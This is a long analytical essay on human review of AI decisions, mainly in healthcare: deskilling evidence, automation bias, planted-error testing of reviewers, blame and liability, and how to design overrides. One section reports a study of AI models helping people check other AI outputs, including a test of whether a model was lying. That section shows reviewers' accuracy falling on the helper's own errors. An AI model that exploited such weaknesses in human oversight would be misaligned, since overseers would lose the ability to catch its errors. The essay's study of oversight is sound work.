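Even a reviewer who can judge cases well without the system may lose that ability once she uses it every day. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this loss of skill at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. During a trial, it was on some days and off on others, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

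Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, and more of them were men. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the decline, but the study had no data on how long doctors spent looking for growths, so they may simply have been more rushed.

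Another result makes it doubtful that loss of skill explains the whole decline. After the clinics introduced the AI, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before. Such systems generally raise the rate in randomised trials, so the patients or the working conditions had probably changed in a way that made adenomas harder to find or less common. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

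Even if the AI caused some of the decline, the doctors may have kept their skills. They averaged almost 28 years' experience, and three months is a short time in which to lose them. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on the AI made the doctors less motivated and less focused when it was off.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) did not find the same decline in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but after adjustment the last did not differ significantly from the first. The AI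 helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it, but did not clearly improve or harm their own skills.

This trial was not randomised either, and it could have missed a moderate loss. Its results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a further study, argues that doctors who use these systems may learn from them. The evidence that AI erodes doctors' skills is therefore mixed. All of it comes from doctors who could already do the examination without AI, so it cannot show what will happen to those who learn with AI from the start.

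### Judging first and asking for explanations

Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, argue that doctors' watchfulness is not a reliable safeguard and suggest designing the work to help doctors stay watchful. The popular idea of making doctors judge a case before they see the system's answer failed in the heart-sound experiment because people abandoned their correct first answers.

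Other professionals have had the opposite problem. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read 40 X-rays of dogs with the help of an AI that was more accurate than they were. Those who made a judgement before seeing the AI's advice rarely changed it afterwards. They agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, so they avoided some of its errors but missed some of its help. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Judging first took no more time overall.

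Judging a case before seeing the system's answer therefore makes people's judgements more independent, but they still have to decide whom to believe when they and the system disagree. A hospital could make this approach more useful by sending disagreements to a second doctor who doesn't know which answer came from the system.

The evidence so far suggests that explaining a system's reasoning does not reliably help reviewers see where it goes wrong. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* describes an experiment in which physicians saw a language model's answer to a case and then its reasoning. Seeing the reasoning did not reduce the influence of biased answers, though the estimates are too imprecise to show how large that influence was. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports more generally that explanations do not consistently reduce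 automation bias and sometimes make people trust a wrong answer more.

An explanation is more useful if it contains something the reviewer can check elsewhere. The Allegheny tool showed only a score. If it had also showed its inputs, workers might have noticed that it had recorded no previous reports for a family they knew had several. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that showing the inputs might also have done harm, because workers who trusted the summary might have stopped opening the files.

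Bainbridge also argued that, for a person to retrace a computer's decisions, the computer must use methods and work at a speed that the person can follow, even if other methods would work better. An organisation that chose a system because people could not weigh so many facts might have to accept less accuracy so that people can review the system's decisions.

### Planted errors and practice

A reviewer who rarely encounters errors gets little practice at recognising them. If she reads 100 cases a day and the system is wrong once in 1,000 cases, she will encounter about one error every two working weeks. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) recommends planting known errors among the cases and measuring how often reviewers catch them.

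One planted error a day would give her 100 tests in about five months. The software would have to stop a planted error from affecting a real patient, even if she missed it. The best errors to plant would be ones the system has made before, since invented ones may be too easy to catch.

Planted errors would also change what she expects. In this example she would see errors about eleven times as often as the system makes them, and might start to reverse more correct outputs. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators distrust it. The hospital should therefore tell reviewers that it plants errors and how often the system is really wrong, and check whether they start to reverse more correct outputs. Neely cites no trial showing that such tests make reviewers better at catching real errors, so the case for using them to measure reviewers is stronger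 than for using them as training.

Bainbridge suggested preserving operators' skills by letting them control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or else practise on a simulator. Occasional practice may not be enough, however. In the Polish study, doctors did almost half of their examinations without AI after its introduction. If the AI did weaken their performance, that much practice did not prevent it.

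Practice on live cases also harms some patients if the system is better than the doctor. Suppose the system is wrong in 2% of cases and the doctor in 5%. If she handles 50 of every 1,000 cases alone, she will make on average 1.5 more errors than the system would have made. Practising on old cases with known outcomes would avoid that harm. This works well for photographs and recordings, but less well for a colonoscopy, where part of the skill is moving the camera.

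### AI help for reviewers

Developers increasingly hope AI can help people check AI. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* tested two ways to do this. In one, Sonnet gave three possible answers in random order, with a reason for each. In the other, Google's Gemini split the question into parts and filled in those where its confidence was high.

| | Without help | Three answers from Sonnet | Parts filled in by Gemini |
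|---|---|---|---|
| Right overall | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Right when Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | not compared |
| Right when Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | not compared | 21.8% |
| Recognised detailed unsafe plans | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

With Gemini's help, people's overall scores rose only slightly, but they became much worse at correcting Gemini's errors. The help improved their answers mostly on questions that Gemini could already answer, where a reviewer adds nothing. These comparisons were observational, so the help may not have caused all of the difference.

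Even when the right answer was among Sonnet's three but wasn't its top answer, people seldom found it. On a test of whether a model was lying, they chose the right answer in only 11% of the cases where they picked one of the three.

A helper might do better if its errors differed from the system's, but another AI's errors may not differ enough. Sonnet's and Gemini's errors correlated more with each other (0.60) than with people's (0.41). A more promising helper would find evidence, such as the relevant pages of a family's file, and leave the judgement to the reviewer. The workers in the Allegheny study had access to this kind of evidence, while the doctors did not.

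### Measuring whether a reviewer can do the job

Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight: the person and the system together should do better than the system alone, or they should do no worse than the person alone. A hospital that introduced a system because it outperformed its doctors should use the first standard in normal operation, since review that meets only the second can make care worse than the system alone would. The second is a reasonable test during a breakdown, when the system performs too poorly to be a useful benchmark.

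To apply the stricter standard, the hospital needs the reviewer's catch rate and her false-reversal rate. It can measure the catch rate by planting errors, because real errors are too rare. If the system is wrong in 2% of cases, she must review about 5,000 cases to see 100 errors, and many of those may never be identified as errors.

The hospital can estimate the reviewer's false-reversal rate from her ordinary work. It needs to find out what happened only in the cases where she overruled the system, and then divide the false reversals by the number of correct outputs, which is close to the total number of cases if the system is rarely wrong. Ordinary work is not enough when overruling the system hides whether it was right, as when a reviewer detains someone the system would have released.

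The false-reversal rate needs a much larger sample than the catch rate. Suppose a reviewer catches 60 of 100 planted errors and reverses 3 of 300 correct outputs. If the system is wrong in 20 of every 1,000 cases, she would correct 12 errors and add about 10, a small benefit. The uncertainty in her catch rate applies only to the 20 wrong outputs, so it changes the result by about 2 errors in either direction. The uncertainty in her false-reversal rate applies to the other 980 and could change the result by about 11, so she might be doing considerable harm. Testing her on 3,000 correct outputs instead of 300 would reduce that uncertainty to about 3 or 4 errors.

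The hospital should also regularly test her without the system, using cases with known answers, and compare her scores with those from before it adopted the system. A falling score would show that she was losing the ability to judge cases on her own, even if her work with the system still looked good.

Finally, the hospital should hold drills in which the system gradually starts to fail on old cases, and record how many cases pass before the reviewer reports a problem. She should not know when a drill will begin. If most reviewers finish without reporting anything, as the participants in the heart-sound experiment did, the hospital cannot count on them to detect a breakdown and will have to use automatic monitoring and audits instead.

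## Who should answer for a wrong decision?

A reviewer who cannot tell when a system is failing may still have to answer for its mistakes. Whether that is fair depends on which kind of responsibility she has. People use "responsibility" to mean causing an outcome, controlling it, explaining it or being liable for it, and these can apply to different people in a single case.

### One mistake, several answers

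*Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare* (Thieme, Rajamohan and colleagues, 2024) examines a routine hospital task that AI could help with. Patients who cannot eat may need a feeding tube through the nose, and staff use a chest X-ray to check that it has reached the stomach. Up to 3% of tubes end up in the airways instead, where feeding can cause serious harm or death.

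Suppose a hospital uses an AI to check these X-rays. It wrongly classes a tube as safe, a doctor glances at the image and agrees, and liquid feed enters the patient's lungs. The model's error and the doctor's approval both helped cause the injury. The doctor could have stopped this one feed by noticing the mistake. The developer controlled the model, the hospital decided how long the doctor had for each X-ray, and the regulator could have refused to approve the system. The hospital's insurer will probably pay compensation. The doctor can explain why she agreed, but only the developer can find out why the model was wrong.

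Organisations often don't settle who should answer for a wrong decision until somebody is hurt. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, mentions a study in which radiologists were responsible for diagnosing blood clots in the lungs, but it remained unclear who should answer for 12 missed cases.

### The moral crumple zone

After an accident, blame often falls on whoever was nearest. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over the system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person who takes the blame similarly protects the reputation of the technology.

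One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft lost its automatic protection against stalling. A junior pilot pulled the nose up, which made the aircraft stall. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. Airbus knew these sensors could ice up and had started replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots' loss of control.

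The rules for certifying autopilots make pilots more likely to be blamed. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, no part of the machine has officially failed, and only the pilot is left to blame. US regulations also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the computer controls.

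In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and the car's own automatic braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault but that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber. The driver, who had been looking away from the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment.

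Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The blame fell on its manufacturer. The accidents became public only after months of investigation, and the technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned. A person is easier to blame if she seems to have had a chance to act. Giving a reviewer an override she can't use well may therefore expose her to blame more than it protects anyone else.

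Elish's evidence is about public blame in a few well-known accidents, and she doesn't claim that the operators did nothing wrong. Courts sometimes hold people other than the operators responsible. After the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic company, three of them managers, of negligent homicide.

### Doctors as guarantors of software

Toro-Tobon and his colleagues argued in the BMJ in May 2026 that keeping a "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors. The FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before acting on them. Such review allows hospitals to adopt the technology faster, but it relies on busy doctors to find errors reliably in systems whose workings they cannot see. If they can't, they are still ultimately responsible for the safety of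 a product that somebody else designed.

The shift is greatest where no regulator has examined the product. Toro-Tobon and his colleagues point out that hospitals often develop their own risk scores for emergency departments without regulation, and that generative AI in primary care is often an unregulated general-purpose tool. US law exempts some decision support software from medical device regulation partly because a doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

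The EU's AI Act regulates providers and deployers more heavily, but *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* finds a similar gap there. The clinician must exercise oversight while depending on a system that the provider designed and the hospital chose.

### What a named professional offers

Patients may still be better off with a doctor who answers for the decision. *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care*, a review of earlier research, found that patients did not know whether the developer, the hospital or the doctor would answer for an AI's mistake. They also wanted to be able to challenge the AI's judgements. One patient called the AI "just a tool" and held the doctor responsible for checking. In a survey cited by *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, 92.3% of patients thought doctors needed to oversee AI in endoscopy.

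Holding a named doctor responsible also makes it harder to blame the software. Some people in a Welsh survey, *Barriers and Facilitators to Health Care AI Adoption*, worried that clinicians or the government would use AI as an excuse for their own failures. A patient who sues a doctor also doesn't have to work out what went wrong inside a model. In Health Tech World's *AI could bring healthcare liability challenges, experts warn*, the Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen warns that patients may struggle to get information about an AI product, propose a reasonable alternative design, or prove that the product caused the harm.

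But recording who made a decision does not guarantee that anyone will explain it. *The struggle against perceived negligence* describes interviews with patients who had been harmed in Norwegian hospitals, in cases that did not involve AI. Few had received an apology or a detailed explanation, and none had met the staff involved to discuss what had happened. A hospital could offer redress more reliably by naming someone with the time and authority to investigate. That person need not be the doctor who made the decision.

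The other half of the defence is that people take more care when they have to answer for the result. This works only if more care leads to better decisions. The reviewer who caught half of a system's 20 errors in 1,000 cases, but reversed 3% of its correct outputs, left about 39 errors in total. Suppose the hospital punishes her for every error she misses, and she becomes more suspicious. She now catches 60% of the errors but reverses 5% of the correct outputs, which leaves 8 of the system's errors and adds 49 of her own, for a total of 57. If the hospital punished her for false reversals instead, she might stop overriding the system.

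### Bail judges and visible mistakes

A judge who releases someone before trial can face public anger if that person commits a crime. If she demands money bail and the defendant stays in jail because he can't pay, nobody will know whether he would have behaved well. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) tested whether an official recommendation to be lenient changes what judges do, perhaps by letting them share the blame.

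In Albright's model, a judge demands money bail when

*p*ₘ × *C*ₘ > *p*ₔ × *C*ₔ

Here *p*ₘ is the chance of misconduct if the judge releases the defendant without money bail, and *p*ₔ is the chance that he will stay in jail if she demands it. *C*ₘ and *C*ₔ measure how much those outcomes would harm her, mainly by damaging her reputation. Suppose *p*ₘ is 20% and *p*ₔ is 50%. If misconduct would harm her three times as much as a detention, she compares 0.6 with 0.5 and demands bail. If a recommendation to release him reduces her share of the blame, so that misconduct would harm her only twice as much, she compares 0.4 with 0.5 and releases him without bail, even though her forecast hasn't changed.

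In June 2011 a new Kentucky law recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, which meant a score below 14 out of 24 on a simple points checklist. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could already see each defendant's risk level, so the law was an unusually good test of whether recommendations affect judges only by telling them about risk. If they do, the law should not have changed judges' decisions.

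Albright used about 131,000 cases to compare defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it, before and after the law. Lenient decisions increased by about 40% in these marginal cases. The law also required judges to hear the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimated that judges had already been using it in about 80% of cases and, after allowing for this, found that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for defendants with a minor charge and no risk factors, whose low risk was obvious without a score.

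The results fit the theory that recommendations make a mistake less damaging to the judge personally, but Albright did not measure how much blame judges expected. Judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought the legislature was entitled to set policy. They also had to give a reason for rejecting it, though a few words on the telephone were enough.

Recommendations can also lead people to make harsher decisions. If a tool labels a patient high risk, a therapist who sends him home may expect more blame than if there had been no tool. The endocrinologist with the thyroid nodule had the same reason to order a biopsy.

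The Kentucky case also shows why it matters who set the threshold. Before the law, judges released only 32% of defendants without money bail, while the new recommendation applied to 90%. Recommending leniency only for scores below 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. The legislature chose the more lenient threshold, so it should answer for the overall release rate, even though a judge signed each order. Albright told the Minneapolis Fed that some of the blame for a lenient choice may now go to the legislature (McKay 2025, *Who decides?*).

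### Whom people blame for a missed diagnosis

Hospitals may also keep a doctor involved because they expect the public to be more forgiving. *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on missed diagnoses. In the first, 299 people, nearly all in the UK, held the hospital most responsible when an AI acted alone (an average rating of 5.80), less when a doctor and an AI worked together (5.10), and least when a doctor acted alone (4.67). They also said they were most likely to complain or take legal action when the AI acted alone.

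The second experiment, with 602 people, compared three ways of involving the doctor. Cambridge Judge Business School, where one of the researchers works, says that in autonomous collaboration, the AI does the main work and the doctor has a limited oversight role. In sequential collaboration, the AI produces an output and the doctor reviews it or builds on it. In interactive collaboration, the doctor makes an independent assessment and combines it with the AI's.

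| Who made the diagnosis | Hospital's responsibility | Likelihood of complaint | Likelihood of legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| Autonomous collaboration | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| Sequential collaboration | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Interactive collaboration | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Doctor alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

When a doctor only supervised or reviewed the AI, the hospital was not clearly better protected than when the AI acted alone, because the differences in ratings could be due to chance. When the doctor made her own assessment, people held the hospital about as responsible as when no AI was involved, and said they were less likely to complain than when the AI acted alone. They also said they were less likely to take legal action, but that difference could be due to chance.

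Choi and colleagues measured reactions to the hospital but not to the doctor, so it isn't clear whether her involvement reduced the total blame or moved it onto her. People's answers about an imaginary case also may not predict whether they would sue. But the results give hospitals a reason to make the doctor's involvement visible, which is easier than giving her enough time to make an independent assessment. A hospital that only advertised her involvement would be creating a moral crumple zone, where she could be blamed for a decision she had little control over.

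### Making the user pay

Under English negligence law, a doctor has to pay for a wrong choice only if it was unreasonable. Berz (2026) explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that, under a test drawn from two cases, a doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, provided that the practice has a logical basis. A doctor who rejects the advice of a more accurate AI and turns out to be wrong is therefore not automatically negligent. Berz argues that doctors should have a duty to use or follow such a system only if their institution has endorsed the system and they have enough information to judge its advice.

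But what counts as reasonable can change. Stanford HAI (2024), a university institute, points out that failing to adopt a useful tool could eventually count as harmful. A doctor could then face a claim for using AI badly or for not using it.

A hospital can also write its own liability rules. The Shenzhen hospital described in *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine* holds developers liable for proven design flaws and takes responsibility for training and proper deployment. A clinician who overrides a correct recommendation is liable for any harm that results. If the clinician and the AI are both wrong, the hospital, the developer and independent experts review how to share the liability.

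These rules seem balanced but could discourage good overrides. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 60% chance that the AI is wrong. She expects to bear all of the liability if she wrongly overrides it, and a third if she wrongly follows it. Her expected share of the liability is 40% if she overrides the AI (a 40% chance of bearing all of it) and 20% if she follows it (a 60% chance of bearing a third). She would therefore protect herself by following advice that she thinks is probably wrong. Overriding would be safer for her only if she were more than 75% sure that the AI was wrong.

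### Making the hospital or the developer pay

Hospitals are often better placed than doctors to pay, because they choose the system, set the workload and can monitor results across many patients. But a hospital can't always inspect or change a model it has bought. If it had to pay for every fault, it might avoid systems that would help its patients.

The case for holding the developer liable is stronger for autonomous systems because no doctor examines the individual result. Since 2019, the American Medical Association's policy has been that developers of autonomous clinical systems should accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and insure themselves against it. According to the Korean outlet Bizhankook, the association also emphasises that AI should work under human supervision and responsibility. The two positions are consistent only if supervision involves real control.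 Otherwise a developer could avoid liability by adding a doctor who signs off the results. According to Silva's *First global consensus sets rules for AI in endoscopy* (2025), the World Endoscopy Organization warned that clinicians may face new legal risks because there are no clear standards for using these tools.

The EU is about to make it easier to sue developers. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software, including AI. A manufacturer must compensate people for death, injury and certain other damage caused by a defective product, even if it was not negligent. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can't reduce what it owes a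 patient by arguing that a doctor should have caught the error.

A wrong output does not necessarily make a product defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, or that the law requires. A screening system that detects 87% of people with eye disease, as its maker promised, will miss the other 13%. A patient whose disease it misses may have no claim unless she can show that the system performed worse than it should have.

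The EU also considered making negligence claims easier. The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have let courts presume in some circumstances that a defendant's fault had caused an AI's harmful output. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025, so claims against hospitals and doctors still depend mainly on national law. Berz notes that the proposal treated cases where a clinician acts on an AI's advice as no harder than ordinary negligence cases. She disagrees, because such systems can rely on misleading patterns in their data that a doctor cannot see.

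American patients face more obstacles when a person supervises the system. According to the American Council on Science and Health, they must show that the doctor acted unreasonably in using or departing from a recommendation. Cohen adds that hospitals and developers may blame each other, and that their contracts may already have shifted liability from one to the other. A hospital, for example, may have agreed in advance to pay for a developer's mistakes.

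### When control is shared or nobody could have known

Most of these proposals rest on the principle that accountability should follow effective control. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a commentary with four conditions that help define such control. The person must know enough about the system, have time to assess its outputs, have the authority to challenge them and be able to intervene in practice. The doctor who checked the feeding tube had the ability and authority to stop the feed. The hospital should answer for the mistake if it set a pace that gave her only a few seconds for each X-ray, but she should answer for it if she had plenty of time and didn't look.

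Applied too simply, the principle would reward organisations for knowing as little as possible. A hospital that never audited its AI could claim it had no way of detecting the fault. The test must therefore also include control the hospital could reasonably have had. Berz applies similar reasoning to evidence, arguing that courts may draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep or disclose records within its control.

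Liability is harder to assign when two parties share control, because splitting the damages can leave neither with enough reason to prevent the harm. Suppose a fault in the feeding-tube system causes $600,000 of harm a year, and either the hospital or the developer could prevent it for $400,000. If they split the damages equally, each would save only $300,000 by acting, so neither has a financial reason to do it. Making one of them pay in full solves this. For example, the developer could pay for faults in the model, and the hospital for faults in its X-ray machines or staffing. If an injury has both causes, the patient should be able to claim the full damages from either party, and the two can then settle their shares.

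The principle gives no answer if nobody could have foreseen the error. Negligence law then usually leaves the patient without compensation. In a 1954 English case that Berz cites, two men had been paralysed after disinfectant seeped through invisible cracks into their anaesthetic. They lost because nobody at the time of their operations knew that this could happen. The new EU directive can still leave such patients without compensation, because a manufacturer can generally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available. Member states may limit that defence.

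In such cases, a fund can pay injured people without blaming anyone. New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation covers injuries caused by medical treatment without requiring patients to prove fault, and patients generally give up the right to sue for compensation. A similar fund for AI injuries could collect contributions from developers and hospitals in proportion to their use of these systems. It would still need to find out what went wrong, because an error is foreseeable once it has injured somebody. A developer or hospital that learns of the first injury and leaves the system unchanged should answer for the next one.

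## How a designer can choose where to place review, override and accountability

A hospital doesn't have to wait for the first injury to find out who could have prevented it. It can settle in advance who reviews the system's outputs, who may overrule them and who answers for the result. It should take these decisions in order, because each one narrows the next:

1. Which human limit is the system meant to compensate for?
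2. How well do the person, the system and the two together do on the same cases?
3. What does the person know about a case that the system does not?
4. How much time is there, and can anyone undo a mistake?
5. Who may override the system in each direction?
6. Who controls each part of the work, and so should answer for it?
7. What will the organisation check afterwards, and what result will make it stop?

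### What a reviewer would add

A designer who names the human limit a system is meant to compensate for can rule out some kinds of review. There are too few radiologists in German breast screening, and they interpret hundreds of images a week, most of which show no cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. A service that buys an AI to reduce this workload and then has a radiologist confirm every result keeps the work it wanted to reduce. If the limit is inconsistency, letting a single reviewer reverse any output brings more of it back than requiring two reviewers to agree.

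The designer then needs to know how well the person and the system perform separately and together. A hospital can measure their separate performance before it gives the system any power over decisions, by running it while staff work as usual without seeing its output. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a British trial, GEMINI, in which the first readers of each mammogram could not see the AI's opinion, so neither judgement influenced the other. The hospital can later measure how staff and the system perform together by showing the output to a random half of its staff.

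Reviewers who say they have information the system lacks should specify it. If it is already in the patient's file, engineers may be able to add it to the system's inputs, which would remove that reason for review. If someone can learn it only by examining or talking to the patient, the hospital should send cases where it matters to a person who will do that. A reviewer who has only the system's inputs can't add information, though she may still interpret those inputs better.

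### How long a mistake lasts

A mistake can be reversed only if somebody discovers it in time. When a screening system raises a false alarm, the patient has another test, which usually shows that she is healthy. She may have had weeks of worry and perhaps a biopsy, but the hospital learns of the mistake. When the system wrongly clears a patient, nobody looks again until she falls ill or comes back for her next screening.

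*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* suggests that an audit afterwards may be enough for administrative tasks, while diagnosis and treatment need stronger control beforehand. This is a reasonable starting point, but the type of task is only a rough guide to how much harm an error can do. A booking system that cancels a cancer patient's scan can do more damage than a diagnostic system that orders an unnecessary blood test.

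Patients can discover some mistakes themselves. *Preventive governance for patient-centred medical AI* argues that they should be able to question an AI's recommendation and get a human review, and that a right to refuse AI means little without a reasonable alternative. These protections help a patient who doubts the treatment she is offered, but do little for one who receives a reassuring result and has no reason to question it.

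### Different rules for each direction

An override can move a case towards more action or less. Mistakes in the two directions differ in how much harm they do and how likely anyone is to notice them, so a designer may want to let a person override in only one direction. A useful default is to let one person move a case towards the outcome whose mistakes are milder and easier to discover, and to require a second person's agreement for the opposite move.

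*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes a system that reads prostate scans and sends uncertain ones for manual review. A user who doubts any other output can easily refer the case to a radiologist and record why. A mistaken referral adds one reading. In GEMINI, senior radiology staff reviewed cases where the AI flagged a woman for recall and the human readers did not. The AI could not cancel a recall that people had decided on.

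How a service settles disagreements can matter as much as the AI's accuracy. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* pools studies covering more than a million examinations. When the AI acted as an independent reader, the change in the number of women recalled ranged from a 20% fall to a 90% rise, depending partly on the rules for resolving disagreements.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, show that letting people overrule an AI can reduce false alarms but also dismiss correct warnings. Using mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres, they replaced the second human reader with an AI made by Google, which employs several of the researchers. Pairs of readers then settled disagreements and, at one centre, also checked recalls on which the first reader and the AI agreed. Their decisions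 raised the share of healthy women correctly cleared from 88.2% to 96.8%. But they also overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had correctly flagged a woman who had cancer or developed it within about three years. Of the cancers that later appeared between screenings, the share flagged for recall fell from 32.4% before the pairs' review to 8.8% after it.

By the study's figures, the pairs prevented about 3,900 false recalls and lost about 117 true ones, a ratio of 33 to one. Only the first human reader had made some of the lost recalls. The losses may be less serious than they look, because earlier treatment would not have helped all of these women. The readers also had some reason to distrust the AI, which had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 overruled cases where the position of the cancer was known. Extra information did not prevent the readers' mistakes. Three quarters of the 93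 women had earlier mammograms on file, and readers said these had changed their decision in about two thirds of those cases. An earlier image that looked much the same may have wrongly reassured them.

Police in Spain use an algorithm called VioGén to estimate the risk that an abuser will attack a woman again. Officers can override it by raising her risk level, but they followed the algorithm 95% of the time, according to The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022). The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports on a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed. VioGén had scored 55 of the women as facing negligible or low risk.

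The scores seem to have carried some information despite those 55 deaths. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that about 85% of the women with active cases were classed as facing little risk in late 2024. If the scores had carried no information, roughly 83 of the 98 women would have had low ones, rather than 55. But more than half of the victims were still in the group that gets the least protection. A stronger rule would require any officer who leaves a score low after hearing of a specific danger, such as an abuser who has just discovered the woman's new address, to explain why in writing.

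### Whether anyone could do the reviewer's job

A rule about overrides achieves nothing if the reviewer cannot carry it out. A designer can check whether the reviewer meets the four conditions that Duke Health summarises from a commentary by Davy van de Sande and colleagues: knowledge, time, authority and the practical ability to intervene. The last two are easy to confuse, but a reviewer may have the authority to reject a result and still be unable to intervene, for example if the software has already sent the patient a letter.

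*Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026) applies conditions like these to one named person and one specific duty. The designer asks what this person must check, how much work that takes, and whether she has the information, time and authority to do it. If there is a single serious shortfall, the arrangement fails the test. She doesn't need the final say if she can pass a problem to someone who will act on it. Atiku and colleagues developed the test from online discussions, mostly among nurses, and nobody has yet shown that using it prevents errors. They also warn that managers may fill the time an AI saves with more patients before anyone has measured how much checking remains.

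A reviewer can meet all four conditions and still do the job badly because of how she understands it. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, researchers asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee an AI that had marked students' tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Most began by regrading everything and comparing their marks with the AI's. All four groups concluded this was inefficient, and some participants felt bored, useless or stressed.

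Participants were happier with a narrower purpose. One looked for students whom the AI might have failed unjustly and had a more positive experience than the rest of the group. When the groups designed their own screens on paper, they all added ways to sort or group the answers, for example to find borderline cases. Two groups left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each answer, because deciding on every test would have drawn them back into grading. One preferred to spot errors first and correct them later.

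A hospital could copy much of this, with some changes. Without an "accept" button, it needs another record of which cases the reviewer opened, or it cannot tell whether the reviewer agreed with the AI or never looked. It should also choose the cases itself, because some participants considered checking the tests that were easiest or most fun. The workshops were short and did not measure whether the new designs helped anyone catch more errors. But they suggest that it is better to give reviewers a specific task, such as finding the ill patients among 5,000 uncertain scans, than to ask them to check the AI.

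### An invented example with 100,000 scans

Suppose a screening service reads 100,000 scans a year, 1,000 of them from people with a disease. All figures in this example are invented. The system alone misses 80 of these people and raises 4,950 false alarms, so it flags 5,870 scans.

In Design A, a person reviews every scan. She catches 24 of the 80 missed cases but wrongly dismisses 46 true alarms. She also clears 2,970 false alarms and raises 1,881 new ones.

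In Design B, she reviews the 5,870 flagged scans as she did in Design A, and also reviews the 5,000 negative results the system was least certain about. These 5,000 include 50 of the missed cases. She finds 30 of them and adds 99 false alarms.

In Design C, when the first reader wants to dismiss a flag, the dismissal takes effect only if a second reader agrees. The first reader proposes 3,016 dismissals, and the second approves 14 of true alarms and 2,475 of false ones.

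| | Missed cases | False alarms | Human reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 80 | 4,950 | 0 |
| Design A: review everything | 102 | 3,861 | 100,000 |
| Design B: review flags and uncertain negatives | 96 | 2,079 | 10,870 |
| Design C: as B, with a second reader for dismissals | 64 | 2,574 | 13,886 |

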